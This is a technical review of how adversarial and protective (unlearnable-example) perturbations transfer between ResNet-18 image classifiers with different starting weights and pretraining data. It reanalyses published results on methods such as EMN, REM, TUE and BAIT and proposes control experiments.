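# Transfer of adversarial and protective perturbations between models with different starting weights and pretraining data

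## Perturbations, starting weights and pretraining data

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, usually an image, that makes a trained model give a wrong output. A person normally can't see the difference between the original image and the perturbed one. Early work also found that classifiers with different architectures or different training data often misclassify the same perturbed image. Researchers call this transfer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) tried to explain why it happens.

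Transfer matters a great deal to people who use perturbations defensively. A protective perturbation is a small change that someone makes to their own data so that models cannot learn from it, recognise it or imitate it. For example, a person might add one to a portrait before posting it, to keep a face-recognition service from linking the picture to a name. Because they cannot inspect the service's model (the target), they have to compute the perturbation on a model they do have (the surrogate) and hope that it works on both. A test is white-box if the surrogate and target share the same weights (the numbers that a network adjusts in training) and black-box if they do not. Attack researchers treat the white-box test as the informative worst case. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the black-box test is the demanding one for a protector, because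 the portrait has to defeat the service's own model and not the surrogate.

### Misleading a model and spoiling its training

Some perturbations cause errors in a model that has already been trained, while others interfere with training. An unlearnable example is a training image with a protective perturbation of the second kind, meant to make any model trained on it inaccurate on clean images. The owner of the portrait could want the first kind for protection against an existing recogniser, or the second for protection against a company that scrapes photographs to train its next model.

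Experiments on adversarial perturbations and on unlearnable examples both report accuracy, and low accuracy means the perturbation worked. Experimenters test an adversarial perturbation by adding it to the test images and measuring the accuracy of a model that is already trained. They test unlearnable examples by training a new model on perturbed images and measuring its accuracy on unperturbed test images, which is called clean test accuracy.

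Adversarial perturbations and unlearnable examples also differ in how far they can lower accuracy. An adversarial perturbation can push accuracy to zero because it steers the model towards a wrong answer. A model that has learned nothing useful still guesses, so *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes chance level as the goal for unlearnable examples, which is about 10% with ten equally common classes. A clean test accuracy of 45% is therefore hard to interpret without the clean baseline, the accuracy that the same target reaches when it trains on unperturbed data. Retained protection is the accuracy lost to the perturbation as a share of the gap between that baseline and chance.

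### The budget and the one-step attack

A digital image normally stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual budget in work on unlearnable examples lets a perturbation change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Li and colleagues use this budget, as do Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*. It is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε with ε = 8/255, where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so a perturbation may alter all 3,072 values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

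Goodfellow and colleagues gave a very simple way to spend such a budget. Training a classifier means lowering its loss, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. Write L(f(x; θ), y) for the loss of a model f with weights θ on an image x with label y. Ordinary training works out how the loss responds to each weight and moves the weights downhill. The attack leaves the weights alone, works out how the loss responds to each pixel value, and moves the image uphill:

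δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), y))

The fast gradient sign method changes every value by the full ε, increasing it where an increase would raise the loss and decreasing it where a decrease would. It is called "fast" because it needs only one gradient computation.

A linear model is the simplest case for seeing why such a faint change can be enough. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the model has n weights of average size m, a perturbation that changes each input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by εmn. This shift can be large even when the budget ε is small, because n runs into the thousands. Random noise of the same strength moves the total very little, because its effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They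 allowed a change of 0.25 of the pixel range, far more than 8/255, on images that are almost pure black and white.

### Error-minimising noise

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced error-minimising noise (EMN), which lowers the loss on a training image instead of raising it. The model learns little from an image whose loss is already close to zero, because there is almost no error to correct.

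There is a complication. The model that EMN has to defeat does not exist yet: it will train on the perturbed images, and its weights will depend on the perturbation. Wang and colleagues accordingly set the task out as a problem with two levels:

outer level: choose δ, within the budget, to minimise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ(δ)), yᵢ)

inner level: θ(δ) is the θ that minimises Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The inner level trains the surrogate on the perturbed data, and the outer level adjusts the perturbation to suit the resulting surrogate. Solving this exactly would mean training a network to completion for every candidate perturbation, which nobody does. Since both levels minimise the same quantity, EMN alternates between training the surrogate for a while and adjusting the noise. Li and colleagues remark that this makes it a "min-min" problem rather than a true two-level one.

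This example works through one round with invented numbers. A linear surrogate sorts images of 3,072 values into cats and dogs, where a positive score means cat, and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.02. After a few training steps, one cat photograph scores 0.5, which the standard logistic formula converts into a 62% probability of "cat" and a loss of 0.47. The next step holds the weights fixed and changes the photograph, raising each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowering each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. The score rises by 8/255 × 0.02 × 3,072, or about 1.9, which raises the probability of "cat" to 92% and lowers the loss to 0.08. The gradient sign attack would make exactly the opposite changes, and the surrogate would then classify the photograph as "dog". The round applies the same changes to every other cat photograph and the opposite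 changes to every dog photograph.

Training then resumes. Every cat photograph now carries the same faint pattern and every dog photograph carries its negative, so the pattern predicts the label perfectly, unlike features such as ears or whiskers. Training enlarges the weights that respond to the pattern, the next adjustment of the noise exploits those larger weights, and the loss falls while the surrogate learns little about cats. Another model trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcut. It may then do scarcely better than chance on its test images, because they carry no pattern.

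The method also works on real networks, which are not linear. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that EMN cut clean test accuracy on a ten-class set of small photographs from 93.8% to 14.7%. The noise was also more specific to individual images than the cat-and-dog pattern. When Ren and colleagues shuffled the perturbations among images of the same class, accuracy rose from 15.88% to 30.74%, so part of the effect depended on each image keeping its own perturbation.

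The linear case also suggests how transfer might fail. Suppose a trained target's weights have the same magnitude as the surrogate's, but only a fraction p of them have the same sign. The perturbation then shifts the target's score by (2p − 1)εmn. Half the effect remains when p is 3/4, and none remains when p is 1/2, the average for unrelated weights. An adversarial perturbation needs some of this overlap because the target's weights no longer change. An unlearnable example depends less on it, because its target is still training and can learn weights that respond to the pattern, provided the pattern is easier to learn than the real content of the images. How easy each is to learn depends on the starting weights.

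### Where training starts

The starting values of a network's weights are called its initialisation. In random initialisation, a random number generator produces these values, and a number called the seed determines which ones it produces. The common alternative is to start with the weights of a network already trained on another, typically much larger, dataset. That earlier training is called pretraining, and further training on the new data is called fine-tuning.

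Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, describe the usual procedure as copying the first layers of the pretrained network, giving the remaining layers random weights, and training on the new task. The final layer nearly always needs replacing because the new task has its own list of classes, so even a pretrained target usually starts with some random weights. In full fine-tuning, all the layers keep learning. The alternative is to freeze some layers, keeping their pretrained weights fixed while the rest learn.

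Earlier training still affects a network after full fine-tuning. Yosinski and colleagues pretrained networks on one half of a large photograph collection and fine-tuned them on the other half for 450,000 steps. These networks were still 1.6% more accurate on average than networks trained only on the second half.

Much of the evidence on unlearnable examples comes from one network, ResNet-18. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced this family of networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. In these networks, each small group of layers computes a correction and adds it to the group's input. The 18 counts the layers with learnable weights, excluding normalisation layers, according to the *Lecture Notes* (2023) on neural network architectures. An image passes through one convolutional layer, which slides small filters across it, then four blocks of four convolutional layers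 each, and finally a layer that outputs a score for every class. The four blocks have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, or parallel feature maps. Experimenters often freeze whole blocks, in which case "layers 1 and 2 frozen" means the first two blocks, which contain eight convolutional layers.

Five datasets recur, sometimes as the data that need protecting and sometimes as pretraining data.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Accuracy of uniform guessing |
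|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 labelled training photographs of animals, plants, objects and scenes | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 200 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of animals and vehicles at 32 by 32 pixels, 5,000 per class for training | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of the same size in finer categories, 500 per class for training | 100 | 1% |
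| SVHN | Digits cropped from street photographs of house numbers | 10 | 10% |

SVHN needs a small caution. Its digits are not equally common, and a model that answers "1" every time scores nearly 20%.

### What can differ between surrogate and target

A protector who knows nothing about the target has at least five differences to worry about.

- The random seed. It sets the starting values of every untrained layer and the order in which training images arrive. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit classifier with five seeds and got an error rate of 0.77% four times and 0.83% once. Equal accuracy is thus no sign that two networks have similar weights.
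- The training recipe, meaning the learning rate, the length of training, any random cropping or flipping of images, and the objective itself. Ren and colleagues trained a network on EMN-perturbed images without using the labels, by teaching it to match two altered copies of the same picture, and only afterwards fitted a simple classifier on top. The noise that had ruined ordinary training now cost 0.2 percentage points. Presumably a shortcut from pattern to label has little pull on a network that never sees the labels.
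- The pretraining data. Two ResNet-18s, one pretrained on ImageNet and one on SVHN, start fine-tuning with different features, even though every layer has the same shape.
- The architecture. Between a ResNet-18 and a network of another design there is no one-to-one match of weights to compare, and whatever they share has to lie in how they respond to images.
- The frozen layers. A frozen layer cannot adapt to the perturbation, so whatever it fails to pass on never reaches the layers that are still learning.

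Swapping one downloaded set of pretrained weights for another often changes the seed, the training recipe and the pretraining data at once, which makes the central finding of Wang and colleagues harder to interpret. They studied weight-aware perturbations, which a protector computes on a surrogate that carries a particular set of pretrained weights, and found that noise fitted to one set of ImageNet weights lost much of its effect on models that started from others. They conclude that the noise overfits to particular parameter values. That may be true, but a target with a different pretraining history also has different features it can use instead. It may also have a different clean baseline, in which case part of the apparent loss would be a measurement artifact.

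Yosinski and colleagues faced a similar problem when they measured how much accuracy a network loses if its frozen early layers come from another dataset. They added a control whose frozen layers came from the same dataset, with new, randomly initialized layers on top. The control also lost accuracy when the copied part ended around the fourth or fifth of eight layers, because the new upper layers could not recover the close fit that the original layers had developed by training together. Without the control, this loss would have looked like an effect of the data.

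Experiments on perturbations need the same kind of separation. When a perturbation fails on new weights, which of the differences caused it?

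## A perturbation fitted to one set of ImageNet weights

Noise that ruins a network trained from scratch may do much less harm to a pretrained one. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 images with ordinary EMN noise. A network with random starting weights reached only 18.47% clean test accuracy, while one with pretrained starting weights and blocks 1 and 2 frozen reached 64.93%, against a clean baseline of 90.54%. They think the frozen blocks filter out the noise. Computing the noise on the right pretrained surrogate was effective at restoring the protection, as long as the target started from the same weights.

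### Ten surrogates and four targets

The surrogate was a ResNet-18 with weights that Wang and colleagues label "ImageNet V1". They froze some of its blocks, let the others train, and fitted the noise to the result. The method calculates how the loss responds to each pixel value by working back through every layer, so the noise adapts to the weights of both frozen and trainable blocks. The trainable blocks also adapt to the noise, while the frozen blocks stay fixed.

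They tried every pair and every triple of trainable blocks, but not all four together, which gave ten surrogates and ten versions of the noise. They then trained four targets on each version. The targets also started from V1 weights and differed only in which blocks could train. Wang and colleagues call this a white-box test, although surrogate and target share only their starting weights and diverge once the target starts training.

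The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent. The first two rows come from a separate experiment, in which Wang and colleagues label the targets by their frozen blocks instead of their trainable ones. The final layer is always trained.

| Training images | Target trains blocks 1, 2 | Target trains blocks 2, 3 | Target trains blocks 3, 4 | Target trains blocks 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.42 | 92.73 | 90.54 | 95.21 |
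| Ordinary EMN noise | 43.15 | 46.51 | 64.93 | 55.48 |
| Surrogate trained blocks 1, 2 | 53.24 | 64.82 | 80.11 | 68.73 |
| Surrogate trained blocks 1, 3 | 48.17 | 70.33 | 79.56 | 73.41 |
| Surrogate trained blocks 1, 4 | 33.59 | 48.61 | 72.48 | 52.06 |
| Surrogate trained blocks 2, 3 | 41.02 | 44.15 | 62.37 | 47.85 |
| Surrogate trained blocks 2, 4 | 13.46 | 25.49 | 68.92 | 27.29 |
| Surrogate trained blocks 3, 4 | 13.81 | 30.72 | 48.05 | 32.64 |
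| Surrogate trained blocks 1, 2, 3 | 23.94 | 33.16 | 66.23 | 35.50 |
| Surrogate trained blocks 1, 3, 4 | 34.07 | 43.88 | 53.64 | 44.12 |
| Surrogate trained blocks 1, 2, 4 | 12.35 | 34.21 | 69.47 | 41.93 |
| Surrogate trained blocks 2, 3, 4 | 10.28 | 11.54 | 28.19 | 13.76 |

For example, the target that trains blocks 3 and 4 reaches 80.11% on noise from the first surrogate and 28.19% on noise from the last. Every target in the table starts from the same weights as the surrogate, so the table doesn't test transfer between different starting weights, even though Wang and colleagues' caption refers to four "weight initialization configurations".

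Noise from the surrogate that trained blocks 2, 3 and 4 worked best against every target. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the frozen early layers, which push the noise towards patterns that still work when those layers are frozen. If block 1 can train, it can learn to pick out the noise and pass a strong signal to the later blocks, even if its original filters barely respond to the noise. Noise that relies on this learning fails against a target that keeps block 1 frozen, because that target has only the original filters. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) supports part of this account, reporting that shallow layers tend to learn the perturbation and pass harmful activations to deeper ones.

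The averages across the four targets also fit this explanation. Noise from surrogates with block 1 frozen allowed 32%, and noise from surrogates with block 1 trainable allowed 52%.

A frozen first block can't be the whole explanation, though. The surrogates that trained blocks 2 and 3, or blocks 2 and 4, also kept block 1 frozen, yet their noise allowed 62.37% and 68.92% on the target that trains blocks 3 and 4. Training the same blocks as the target didn't give the best result either. The surrogate that did so produced noise that allowed 48.05%, 20 points more than the best noise. Perhaps the surrogate needs a frozen first block to constrain the noise and as many trainable layers as possible after it to represent a wider range of targets, but this is a guess, since only one of the ten surrogates has that combination.

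Weight-aware noise did not consistently protect better than ordinary EMN noise, although Wang and colleagues write that it did. It allowed higher accuracy than EMN noise in 13 of their 40 cases, including six of the ten surrogates tested against the target that trains blocks 3 and 4. Pretrained weights in the surrogate therefore don't guarantee better protection, even when they match the target's. Li and colleagues found that matching ImageNet weights helped EMN only slightly when every layer of the target could train. Noise from a surrogate with those weights allowed 59.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.82% for noise from a randomly initialised surrogate.

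### The same noise on other weights

Wang and colleagues then tested the noise fitted to V1 weights on targets that started from weights labelled ImageNet V2 and V3, or from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 28% with the matching weights. For the others, their text gives a single bound, "45% or higher". Only one cell of the table, 28.19%, matches the 28% figure, so the noise presumably came from the surrogate that trained blocks 2, 3 and 4, and the targets presumably kept blocks 1 and 2 frozen.

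Their conclusion is that the method "overfits to particular parameter values rather than learning weight-agnostic features".

The noise clearly worked better on the weights it was fitted to, but some of its effect may have carried over to other weights. On a target with blocks 1 and 2 frozen, ordinary EMN noise allowed 64.93% accuracy. With the V1-fitted noise, accuracy was 36.7 points lower on matching weights and up to 19.9 points lower on other weights, so at best slightly more than half of the improvement carried over. If every target shares the clean baseline of 90.54%, retained protection is 77% with matching weights and at most 57% with other weights, compared with 32% for ordinary noise.

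These are upper limits, because 45% is the lowest accuracy that the new targets reached. If a target reached 60%, very little of the improvement would remain. The comparison also depends on the target, since ordinary noise works better against some pretrained weights than others. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues report that accuracy under EMN noise was 65.19% on a target with ImageNet weights but only 57.71% on one with CIFAR-100 weights. The first figure is close to 64.93%, so the frozen layers were probably the same. If so, the V1-fitted noise would be at most 12.7 points better than ordinary noise on the CIFAR-100 target.

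Even a real improvement on the new weights would be hard to attribute, because this surrogate had both pretrained weights and a frozen first block, while EMN normally uses a surrogate with random starting weights and no frozen blocks. The improvement could come from the pretrained features, which other pretrained networks may partly share, or from passing the noise through a block that couldn't adapt to it.

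### What "V2" and "V3" might be

The labels resemble the names of weight files in torchvision, PyTorch's image library. However, PyTorch's *resnet18* documentation page lists only one set of pretrained weights for this network, IMAGENET1K_V1, which has 69.758% accuracy on ImageNet. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* includes V2 weights for several larger networks, including ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. It has none for ResNet-18, and no V3 weights for any network in the family. The V2 and V3 weights in the experiment therefore can't be official torchvision weights for a ResNet-18.

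The weights could be unofficial. The Hugging Face post *Trick or ResNet Treat* compares several networks of this size trained on ImageNet. A standard ResNet-18 with weights called "a1" scores 71.49%, compared with 69.758% for the torchvision weights. The post also lists "V2" networks, but there the label means a pre-activation design, in which normalisation and activation come before each convolution instead of after it. If Wang and colleagues used such a network, they changed the architecture as well as the weights.

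A new set of weights often comes from a new training recipe. PyTorch says its ResNet-18 weights came from "a simple training recipe". According to Hugging Face, the a1 weights were trained with a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), a binary cross-entropy loss (which scores each class separately), and a learning rate that rises at first and then falls along a cosine curve.

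The training recipe can make a considerable difference. PyTorch lists V1 and V2 weights for ResNet-50, both with 25,557,032 parameters. The V2 weights come from a newer recipe and reach 80.858% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.130% for V1. If V2 has a similar meaning in the experiment, the noise was applied to a network that had learned from the same photographs in a different way and may well have had different features.

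Wang and colleagues may instead have trained the V2 and V3 networks themselves, though this can't be determined from the labels alone. If they used the V1 data and recipe and changed only the random seed, their experiment would already contain the most useful control for their conclusion.

The CIFAR-100 target is easier to interpret in one respect, because its pretraining data certainly differ, but its architecture may differ too. The standard network in PyTorch begins with filters 7 pixels wide that move two pixels at a time, followed by a pooling layer that halves the resolution again. A CIFAR image of 32 by 32 pixels therefore reaches block 1 as an 8 by 8 grid. He and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 networks a first layer with filters 3 pixels wide, which keeps the full resolution. If the CIFAR-100 network follows that convention, fine noise reaches its first block in a quite different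 form.

The matching case can occur in practice. Anyone who loads the default pretrained ResNet-18 from torchvision gets the V1 weights, so a protector who guesses V1 will sometimes be right. Wang and colleagues' claim that white-box scenarios do not exist in reality is true of a company's private model, but not in every case.

### One training run, shared features or a tougher target

The noise can overfit only to how the pretrained layers respond to images, so the claim about parameter values can't be literally right. Suppose someone reorders the channels inside a network and rearranges all their connections to match. Most weights are now in different positions, but the network gives the same output for every image and trains in the same way, so noise fitted to the original would work just as well on the reordered copy. It is more useful to ask how much of the original network's response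 to images other networks share.

At least three readings fit the rise from 28% to 45% or more.

- The noise fits one training run. Even a network pretrained on the same photographs with the same recipe would respond differently if it had started from another seed. This is the closest workable version of what Wang and colleagues conclude.
- The noise fits features that come from the pretraining data and recipe. Networks that share both would respond in much the same way, and the noise would fail only when one of them changes.
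- The new targets are tougher. Their pretrained features might make the real content of CIFAR-10 easier to learn, in which case any noise would do worse against them, including noise fitted to their own weights.

Two further experiments could distinguish between these readings. One would test the V1-fitted noise on a target pretrained with the V1 data and recipe but a different seed. The other would fit new noise to different weights, such as V2, and test it on a target that starts from those weights. The table gives rough predictions, assuming that a single reading explains the whole loss.

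| Reading | V1-fitted noise on a new-seed target | V2-fitted noise on a V2 target |
|---|---|---|
| The noise fits one training run | 45% or higher | About 28% |
| The noise fits features from the data and recipe | About 28% | About 28% |
| The new targets are tougher | About 28% | 45% or higher |

The new-seed experiment is the more important of the two for testing the claim that the perturbation overfits to parameter values, because it changes the weights while keeping the data and recipe fixed. It plays the same role as the same-dataset control of Yosinski and colleagues. It also looks feasible, since PyTorch's source code links to the V1 recipe, which researchers could use to train a second ResNet-18.

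If accuracy on the new-seed target rose to an intermediate value, such as 35%, part of the loss would come from the change of training run and the rest from the data, the recipe or the target's general resistance. Several new seeds would be better than one, since a single pair of networks might be unusually similar or different.

There is some evidence against the idea that the CIFAR-100 weights resist noise in general. Wang and colleagues tested seven existing kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 with various pretrained targets. Average accuracy was 58.9% for the target with ImageNet weights and 55.7% for the one with CIFAR-100 weights, whereas general resistance should have made the second figure higher. With the V1-fitted noise, accuracy is higher for the CIFAR-100 weights, so that noise was probably fitted to something the CIFAR-100 network lacks. We can't tell from these averages whether that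 was a feature learned from ImageNet or a peculiarity of one training run, and they don't cover the V2 and V3 weights.

Chance variation is harder to rule out. Wang and colleagues report each accuracy as a single figure, with no spread over repeated runs. AR, a method that generates noise without a surrogate, allowed 79.27% accuracy in one of their tables and 64.05% in another, for what appears to be the same target setup. That 15-point difference is nearly as large as the 17-point rise from 28% to 45%. For each of the four other methods in both tables, the two figures differ by less than 5 points, and for EMN by only 0.26, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole rise. A few repeated runs would show how much of it is due to chance.

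Li and colleagues show that noise fitted to one set of weights can still work on others. Their method, BAIT, ties each perturbation to a wrong class, and they computed the noise on a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights. Averaged over five seeds, the noise held accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14.40% for a target with matching weights and 20.58% for a target pretrained on CIFAR-100. Accuracy for a target pretrained on SVHN was 9.75%, lower than with the matching weights.

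BAIT and the noise of Wang and colleagues have different objectives, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of new weights. Li and colleagues also let all layers of the target train, so even early layers that responded weakly to the noise at first could learn to respond more strongly. The early layers in the cross-weight test were probably frozen, so their response couldn't change. A change of weights may therefore weaken the noise's effect less when more of the target can train.

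## Unlearnable examples against fully fine-tuned models

Even when all its layers can train, a pretrained network largely doesn't learn most kinds of noise as a shortcut the way a randomly started network does. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 images with EMN noise. The randomly started network reached 16.42% clean test accuracy, and the one with ImageNet weights reached 61.82%. The pretrained network reached 84.10% when trained on unperturbed images, so EMN lowered its accuracy by about 22 percentage points, only about 30% of the possible drop to chance accuracy (10%).

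They ran the same test on several other kinds of noise. LSP, or linearly separable perturbations, is sampled from a hand-designed random distribution and needs no surrogate. GUE treats the protector and the trainer as players in a game with different objectives. TUE and REM are older methods that address other weaknesses of EMN, and BAIT is Li and colleagues' proposed method. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

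| Noise | Random starting weights | ImageNet starting weights | Retained protection with ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMN | 16.42 | 61.82 | 30% |
| TUE | 10.67 | 82.72 | 2% |
| REM | 15.18 | 74.46 | 13% |
| LSP | 13.54 | 54.20 | 40% |
| GUE | 13.25 | 23.17 | 82% |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 | 94% |

Results on randomly initialized networks poorly predict results on networks with other starting weights. Of the five older methods, TUE gave the strongest protection against randomly initialized networks but the weakest against networks initialized with ImageNet weights, where it protected almost nothing.

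GUE's protection was fragile, although GUE looks like an exception. When Li and colleagues saved the protected images as JPEG files at quality 90, accuracy under GUE noise rose from 23.17% to 60.94%. The same compression lowers a clean-trained network's accuracy by less than 2 points. GUE's protection also varied widely between architectures. On SVHN with GUE noise, an ImageNet-pretrained VGG-11 reached only 32.14% accuracy, but a ResNet-50 reached 91.74%, against a clean baseline of 92.09%.

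### What TUE and REM were designed to survive

The "transferable" in TUE ("transferable unlearnable examples") refers to two kinds of transfer other than the one that fails here. Ren and colleagues wanted noise that works whether or not the trainer uses the labels, and noise that someone can compute on one dataset and add to another.

For training without labels, they used L_CL, the loss of contrastive learning, which is the copy-matching task that EMN noise had failed to spoil. Noise that lowers this loss gives the network an easy way to match the copies without learning what they depict. For transfer between datasets, they added a term that sorts the perturbations into compact, well-separated clusters, one for each class:

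minimise over θ and δ: Σᵢ L_CL(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ) + λ · L_S(δ, y)

L_S = the average of (σⱼ + σₖ) / dⱼₖ over all pairs of classes j and k

Here σⱼ is the average distance of class j's perturbations from their centre, dⱼₖ is the distance between the centres for classes j and k, and λ sets the weight of the second term. If the perturbations of two classes lie 1 unit from their own centres on average, the ratio is 1 when the centres are 2 units apart and 0.2 when they are 10 units apart. At a low enough ratio, even a linear classifier can predict the label from the perturbation. The images don't appear in L_S, which is why the pattern can transfer to other images.

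In Ren and colleagues' experiments, TUE cut the accuracy of a contrastive network from 90.04% when it was trained on clean CIFAR-10 to 52.38% when it was trained on the perturbed images. Noise computed on CIFAR-10 and added to an equalised version of SVHN limited accuracy to 9.77%, compared with 27.59% for EMN noise transferred in the same way. The pretraining stage in these experiments uses the perturbed images, so the noise can spoil the network's features from the beginning, whereas a network pretrained on ImageNet already has its features before it is trained on any noise.

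REM addresses adversarial training, in which a trainer adds fresh adversarial perturbations to the images at every step. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, found that this undoes EMN, because the added perturbations push the loss back up and the network has something to learn again. REM, or robust error-minimising noise, therefore anticipates the trainer's perturbation δᵃ while choosing the protector's perturbation δᵘ:

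minimise over θ: Σᵢ min over ‖δᵢᵘ‖ ≤ ρᵤ of max over ‖δᵢᵃ‖ ≤ ρₐ of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢᵘ + δᵢᵃ; θ), yᵢ)

The protector's budget ρᵤ must be larger than the trainer's budget ρₐ. Otherwise the trainer could choose δᵃ = −δᵘ and recover the clean image, so the protector could never push the worst-case loss below the loss on that image. Fu and colleagues also average the loss over random crops and similar transformations when computing the noise, because ordinary data augmentation easily defeated an earlier version.

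So both methods aim at robustness to a different training recipe. Neither takes account of what the target knows before training begins.

### The advantage of starting with features

Li and colleagues think that a pretrained network can bypass the shortcut because it already has a path from image content to labels. A simple model makes this plausible. Suppose the final layer starts with zero weights and receives a signal of strength r from the real content and one of strength s from the noise pattern. Both match the label perfectly during training. Each training step enlarges the two weights in proportion to r and s. A signal's contribution to the score is its strength times its weight, so the contributions are in the ratio r² to s².

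As an invented example, a network without useful features might have r = 1 and s = 3. Real content then supplies 10% of the score. If pretraining raises r to 3, real content supplies half. Test images lack the pattern, so their score falls to a tenth of its training value in the first case and to half in the second. Ordinary variation between images can easily outweigh a score that has fallen to a tenth. Full fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so s can grow during training, but real content still has a head start.

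To see how much the networks learn, Li and colleagues measured how far their weights move. They add up the length of every update:

v_t = ‖Δθ₁‖₂ + ‖Δθ₂‖₂ + … + ‖Δθ_t‖₂

Here Δθᵢ is the change in the weights during epoch i, or one pass through the training images. The comparison covers clean, EMN and BAIT images, with every curve divided by the largest final value to put them all between 0 and 1. When networks with random starting weights were trained on unlearnable images, their weights changed very little and their test accuracy stayed low throughout, as the original reasoning behind EMN predicts.

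Path length is a rough measure for comparing networks with different starting weights. It measures how far the weights travel during training, not the distance between their initial and final values, so a network whose weights move away and then return scores high even though it hasn't changed. A pretrained network might also learn a new task with small weight changes, because it already has most of the features it needs. A short path is therefore better evidence of failed learning in a randomly initialized network than in a pretrained one.

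### Tying the noise to a wrong class

BAIT stands for "binding artificial perturbations to incorrect targets". It keeps EMN's inner level, which trains the surrogate to give each perturbed image its real label yᵢ, but changes the label in the outer one:

outer level: choose δ, within the budget, to minimise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ(δ)), tᵢ)

The outer level optimizes perturbations so that the trained surrogate predicts a wrong class tᵢ. The objectives of the two levels therefore conflict in BAIT, unlike in EMN, where both levels use yᵢ.

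BAIT approximates the inner level with a single training step, which Li and colleagues call unrolling:

θ′ = θ − α ∇_θ L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with α = 0.1

It then evaluates the outer loss at θ′ and works out how that loss depends on δ. The perturbation matters in two ways, because it changes the image that the surrogate sees and it has also influenced the step from θ to θ′. Writing L_y for the inner loss and L_t for the outer one, the gradient is

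∂L_t/∂δ − α · (∂²L_y/∂δ∂θ) · ∂L_t/∂θ′

The first term alone would give an ordinary adversarial attack on the updated surrogate. The second term accounts for how the noise affects training and favours noise that makes a training step towards the right label less effective.

Li and colleagues use the outer loss to train a separate network, the generator, which takes an image and outputs its perturbation. They then average the perturbations within each class, so every cat photograph in the finished dataset has the same perturbation.

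The choice of the wrong class follows a curriculum of three stages, each lasting 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. Stage 1 uses "hard negatives", meaning wrong classes that are easy to confuse with the right one, stage 2 picks wrong classes at random, and stage 3 uses the ones least similar to the right class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.68% with stage 1 alone, 20.60% with the first two stages and 14.40% with all three.

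As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the wrong class in stage 1 for a cat photograph is "dog", and the surrogate gives the perturbed photograph a 60% probability of "cat" and 30% of "dog".

1. The inner step trains the surrogate on the label "cat". The probability of "cat" rises to 70% and that of "dog" falls to 22%.
2. The outer loss is now −ln 0.22, or 1.51. The generator changes the perturbation so that the updated surrogate would give "dog" 35%, which lowers the outer loss to 1.05.
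3. Training continues with the new perturbation. The surrogate again learns to answer "cat", this time for a photograph that looks more like a dog to it.
4. In later stages the wrong class might be "ship" and then "truck". To a person the photograph still looks like the same cat.
5. At the end, the average of the perturbations for all the cat photographs becomes the pattern that each of them carries.

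BAIT can overcome pretrained features, possibly because its noise makes them conflict with the training labels. EMN noise makes a cat photograph look more like a cat to the surrogate. This agrees with the photograph's real content, so training doesn't push a pretrained network to stop using that content. BAIT noise makes the pretrained features point to the wrong class, while the shared pattern still predicts the right label, so the target fits the labels better by relying on the pattern.

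The surrogate's accuracy during the optimisation fits this account. At first it rose on both perturbed and clean training images. Later it kept rising on perturbed images but fell towards chance on clean ones. Accuracy on perturbed images was measured against the real labels, so the surrogate never settled on the wrong classes for them. It also didn't simply swap cats with trucks, which would have driven clean accuracy well below chance.

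BAIT also doesn't seem to work by erasing pretrained knowledge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10 and measured how much its ImageNet accuracy fell. After 60 epochs, it had fallen 55.28 points with clean images and 55.35 points with BAIT images.

### Random and pretrained surrogates

If noise has to fit the target's starting weights, it should be much more effective when the surrogate has the same weights. Li and colleagues tested this by recomputing EMN, TUE and REM with ImageNet weights in the surrogate, and BAIT with random weights. The target in each row of the table is a ResNet-18 with ImageNet starting weights and all layers trainable.

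| Noise | Protected data | Random surrogate | ImageNet surrogate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMN | CIFAR-10 | 61.82 | 59.84 | −1.98 |
| EMN | CIFAR-100 | 55.53 | 45.20 | −10.33 |
| TUE | CIFAR-10 | 82.72 | 82.65 | −0.07 |
| TUE | CIFAR-100 | 55.20 | 55.28 | +0.08 |
| REM | CIFAR-10 | 74.46 | 56.08 | −18.38 |
| REM | CIFAR-100 | 55.22 | 34.30 | −20.92 |
| REM | SVHN | 76.45 | 55.26 | −21.19 |
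| BAIT | CIFAR-100 | 22.83 | 20.77 | −2.06 |

Matching weights made no difference to TUE but made a large, consistent difference to REM. EMN gained little from them on CIFAR-10 but about 10 points on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-10 result alone would understate how much they can help EMN.

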